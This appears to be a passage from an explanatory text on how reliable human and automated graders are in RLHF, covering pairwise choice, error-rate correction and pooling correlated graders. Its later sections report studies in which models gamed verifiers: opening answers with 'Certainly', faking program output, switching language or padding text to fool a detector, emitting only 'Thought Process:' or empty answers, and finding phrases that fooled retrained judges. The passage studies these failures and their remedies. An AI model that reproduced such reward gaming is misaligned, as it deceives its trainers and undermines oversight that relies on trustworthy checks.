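In RLHF, graders often choose the better of two answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the chance of picking the right one is the AUC, or Φ(d′/√2) in the equal-variance model. (The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference in evidence between the two answers.) The threshold doesn't affect this choice, so the lay grader and the sceptical expert both pick the right answer 78% of the time, while the discriminating expert does so 88% of the time.

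If the team instead compared separate accept/reject verdicts and tossed a coin when they matched, accuracy would be (1 + J)/2, or 70%, 70% and 80%. A direct comparison does better because it uses how suspicious each answer looks, even when both answers fall on the same side of the threshold. It also removes the effect of differences in scepticism between graders, so a team can combine their choices more safely.

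However, a comparison can't show that both answers are wrong. If 10% of answers are right, only 18% of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and 81% contain two wrong ones. When both are wrong, the grader picks the one that looks better. A reward model trained on such choices may learn a lot about which errors are convincing. A grader who judged each answer separately could have rejected both. The team can reduce this problem by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time.

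"Best-of-N" selection extends the same idea to larger sets. A verifier scores N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues prove that as N grows, this method reaches the same accuracy as an increasingly strict filter, but is less accurate for the same amount of computation.

### Measuring a model's error rate

The share of answers that a grader flags is not the model's error rate. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, the lay grader flags 32% of all its answers, the sceptical expert 52% and the discriminating expert 38%. Because the flag rate is πH + (1 − π)F, where π is the true error rate, a team that knows H and F can recover it:

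π = (flag rate − F)/(H − F).

After the correction, all three flag rates give an error rate of 30%. Without it, improvements look smaller than they are. If a new model made errors in 20% of its answers, the error rate would fall by 10 points, but the flag rates would fall by only 4, 4 and 6.

The correction has the same form as Cai and colleagues' backward correction, and dividing by J magnifies sampling error in the same way. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the estimate is 3.7 points for the lay grader, 3.9 for the sceptical expert and 2.6 for the discriminating expert, compared with 1.4 for perfect labels. The discriminating expert would need about half as many answers as the lay grader to reach the same precision.

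These figures assume that the team knows H and F exactly. If it estimated them from 100 wrong and 100 right answers, this alone would add a standard error of about 8 points for the lay grader, 9 for the sceptical expert and 5 for the discriminating expert. Grading more of the model's answers wouldn't reduce this error, so the team would do better to collect more gold labels.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if H changes between models. Suppose the team uses the lay grader's old rates, 60% and 20%, but the new model's errors are more convincing and the grader now catches only 40% of them. If 30% of the answers are still wrong, the grader flags 26% of all answers, and the formula gives an error rate of 15%. The error rate would appear to have halved when it hadn't changed. To avoid this, the team has to estimate H and F again from the new model's answers.

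### Moving the threshold or improving the grader

Instructions and payoffs can move a grader's threshold, but changing the cutoff on confidence ratings is more flexible. The team can choose the cutoff after grading, and can use a strict one for filtering and a more lenient one for the reward. The formula in the earlier section on other detection tasks gives the best threshold for how bad each kind of error is.

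To improve discrimination, a team needs graders who know more, have more time, use better tools or work together. Tools can also help automatic graders. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves for a simple case that a verifier with a higher catch rate makes best-of-N selection more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improves a language model's judgements by using a finer scoring scale, repeating evaluations and judging criteria separately.

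A better verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. In another study, having a model recheck the answers that the rules rejected added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

Combining several graders is often the easiest option, because it doesn't require anyone to learn the subject. If n graders have the same d′ and the team averages their confidence ratings, the averaging leaves the distance between right and wrong answers unchanged and reduces the noise. The pooled d′ is

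d′ × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the graders' errors, meaning how far they tend to be misled by the same answers. If the errors are independent, three lay graders reach a d′ of 1.90, more than the discriminating expert's 1.68.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Lay graders needed to match the discriminating expert | Highest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no limit |
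| 0.2 | 4 | 2.45 |
| 0.4 | 26 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | 1.55 |

A majority vote improves discrimination less than averaging does because it ignores how confident each grader is. By majority vote, three independent lay graders flag 65% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.64. This is below the expert's d′, and it takes five lay graders to exceed it.

Graders' errors are rarely independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. If that count follows the formula above, ρ was about 0.44. Lay graders with errors this correlated could never quite match the discriminating expert, however many the team hired. In one study, statistical methods that allow for correlation between judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another, they closed at most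 11% of the gap to independent votes.

A team would gain more from graders who make different mistakes than from adding graders of the same kind. A lay grader who checks sources and another who tests calculations may disagree more often than two who read for general plausibility, but they are less likely to make the same errors.

### Mistakes a model can learn to repeat

H, and therefore d′, averages over all the wrong answers in a test set, but training changes which wrong answers the model gives. The discriminating expert accepts 20 of every 100 wrong answers. If these acceptances are random, the model can't make a wrong answer more likely to pass. But suppose the expert always accepts the same 20 because they share some feature, such as a confident reference to a source that doesn't exist, and always rejects the other 80. On the test, d′ is still 1.68 and J is still 0.60.

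A model trained by this expert can learn to put the feature in all of its wrong answers. Those answers then earn a reward of 1 every time, while right answers still earn 0.80 on average, so J falls from 0.60 to −0.20 even though the expert knows as much as before. A less skilled grader whose mistakes are harder to predict could be safer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can check every answer. They compared training with a correct verifier, with one that made random errors, and with several that made repeatable errors. With the correct verifier, both models improved from about 20% of sums right to about 90%.

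Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did some consistent rejections of right answers, even when these were extremely common. One verifier rejected every answer written in English. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Specialists who always reject loosely worded right answers might have a similar effect, since the model could learn to write more precisely. But if a grader rejects every right answer on some subject, the model can't learn that subject.

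Accepting wrong answers in a repeatable pattern did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct verifier.

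Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often answers containing the word were right under the correct verifier. If such answers are better than average, rewarding the word also rewards some useful behaviour, but if they are worse than average and common enough at the start, training reinforces bad answers. Rare words linked to bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

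The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Collapse could follow even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first and J was close to 1. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct sum. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, let through fewer errors at first but gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to miss in that direction.

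Real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that accepted answers that were little more than a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. A model trained against this judge produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another study, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the models learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

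Not every repeatable mistake leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors already present in a real set of program tests, rather than errors introduced by researchers. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests on the same benchmark, a set of simple Python problems, inflated training rewards but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and that the number of faulty programs passing the tests did not grow over 800 steps. The gaps in such tests differ from problem to problem, so the model may have had no general trick to learn.

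Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs and language models acting as graders. People are less consistent, so their mistakes might be harder for a model to exploit. But in RLHF the model usually trains against a reward model. The reward model can average out the graders' random errors if it has enough data, but it will learn the mistakes they share and apply them every time. A shared tendency among experts to accept certain wrong answers may therefore matter more for training than whether their average catch rate is 75% or 80%.

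A positive J on a fixed test set is not enough to show that a reward is safe. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an evenly split set, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, slightly higher than the discriminating expert's. Catch rates can also fall as models improve. One verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a strong model's.

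Occasional checks by a reliable grader can help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier for one training step in every ten, an early plateau became only a delay. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger in its answers and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

Another remedy is to find the answers that fool a judge and train the judge to reject them. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of wrong answers accepted during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse of this kind. But when the researchers searched again, they found new phrases that made the improved judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers. A team that trains its human graders on known errors could run into the same problem, so it would need to keep testing the graders on wrong answers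 from its latest model.
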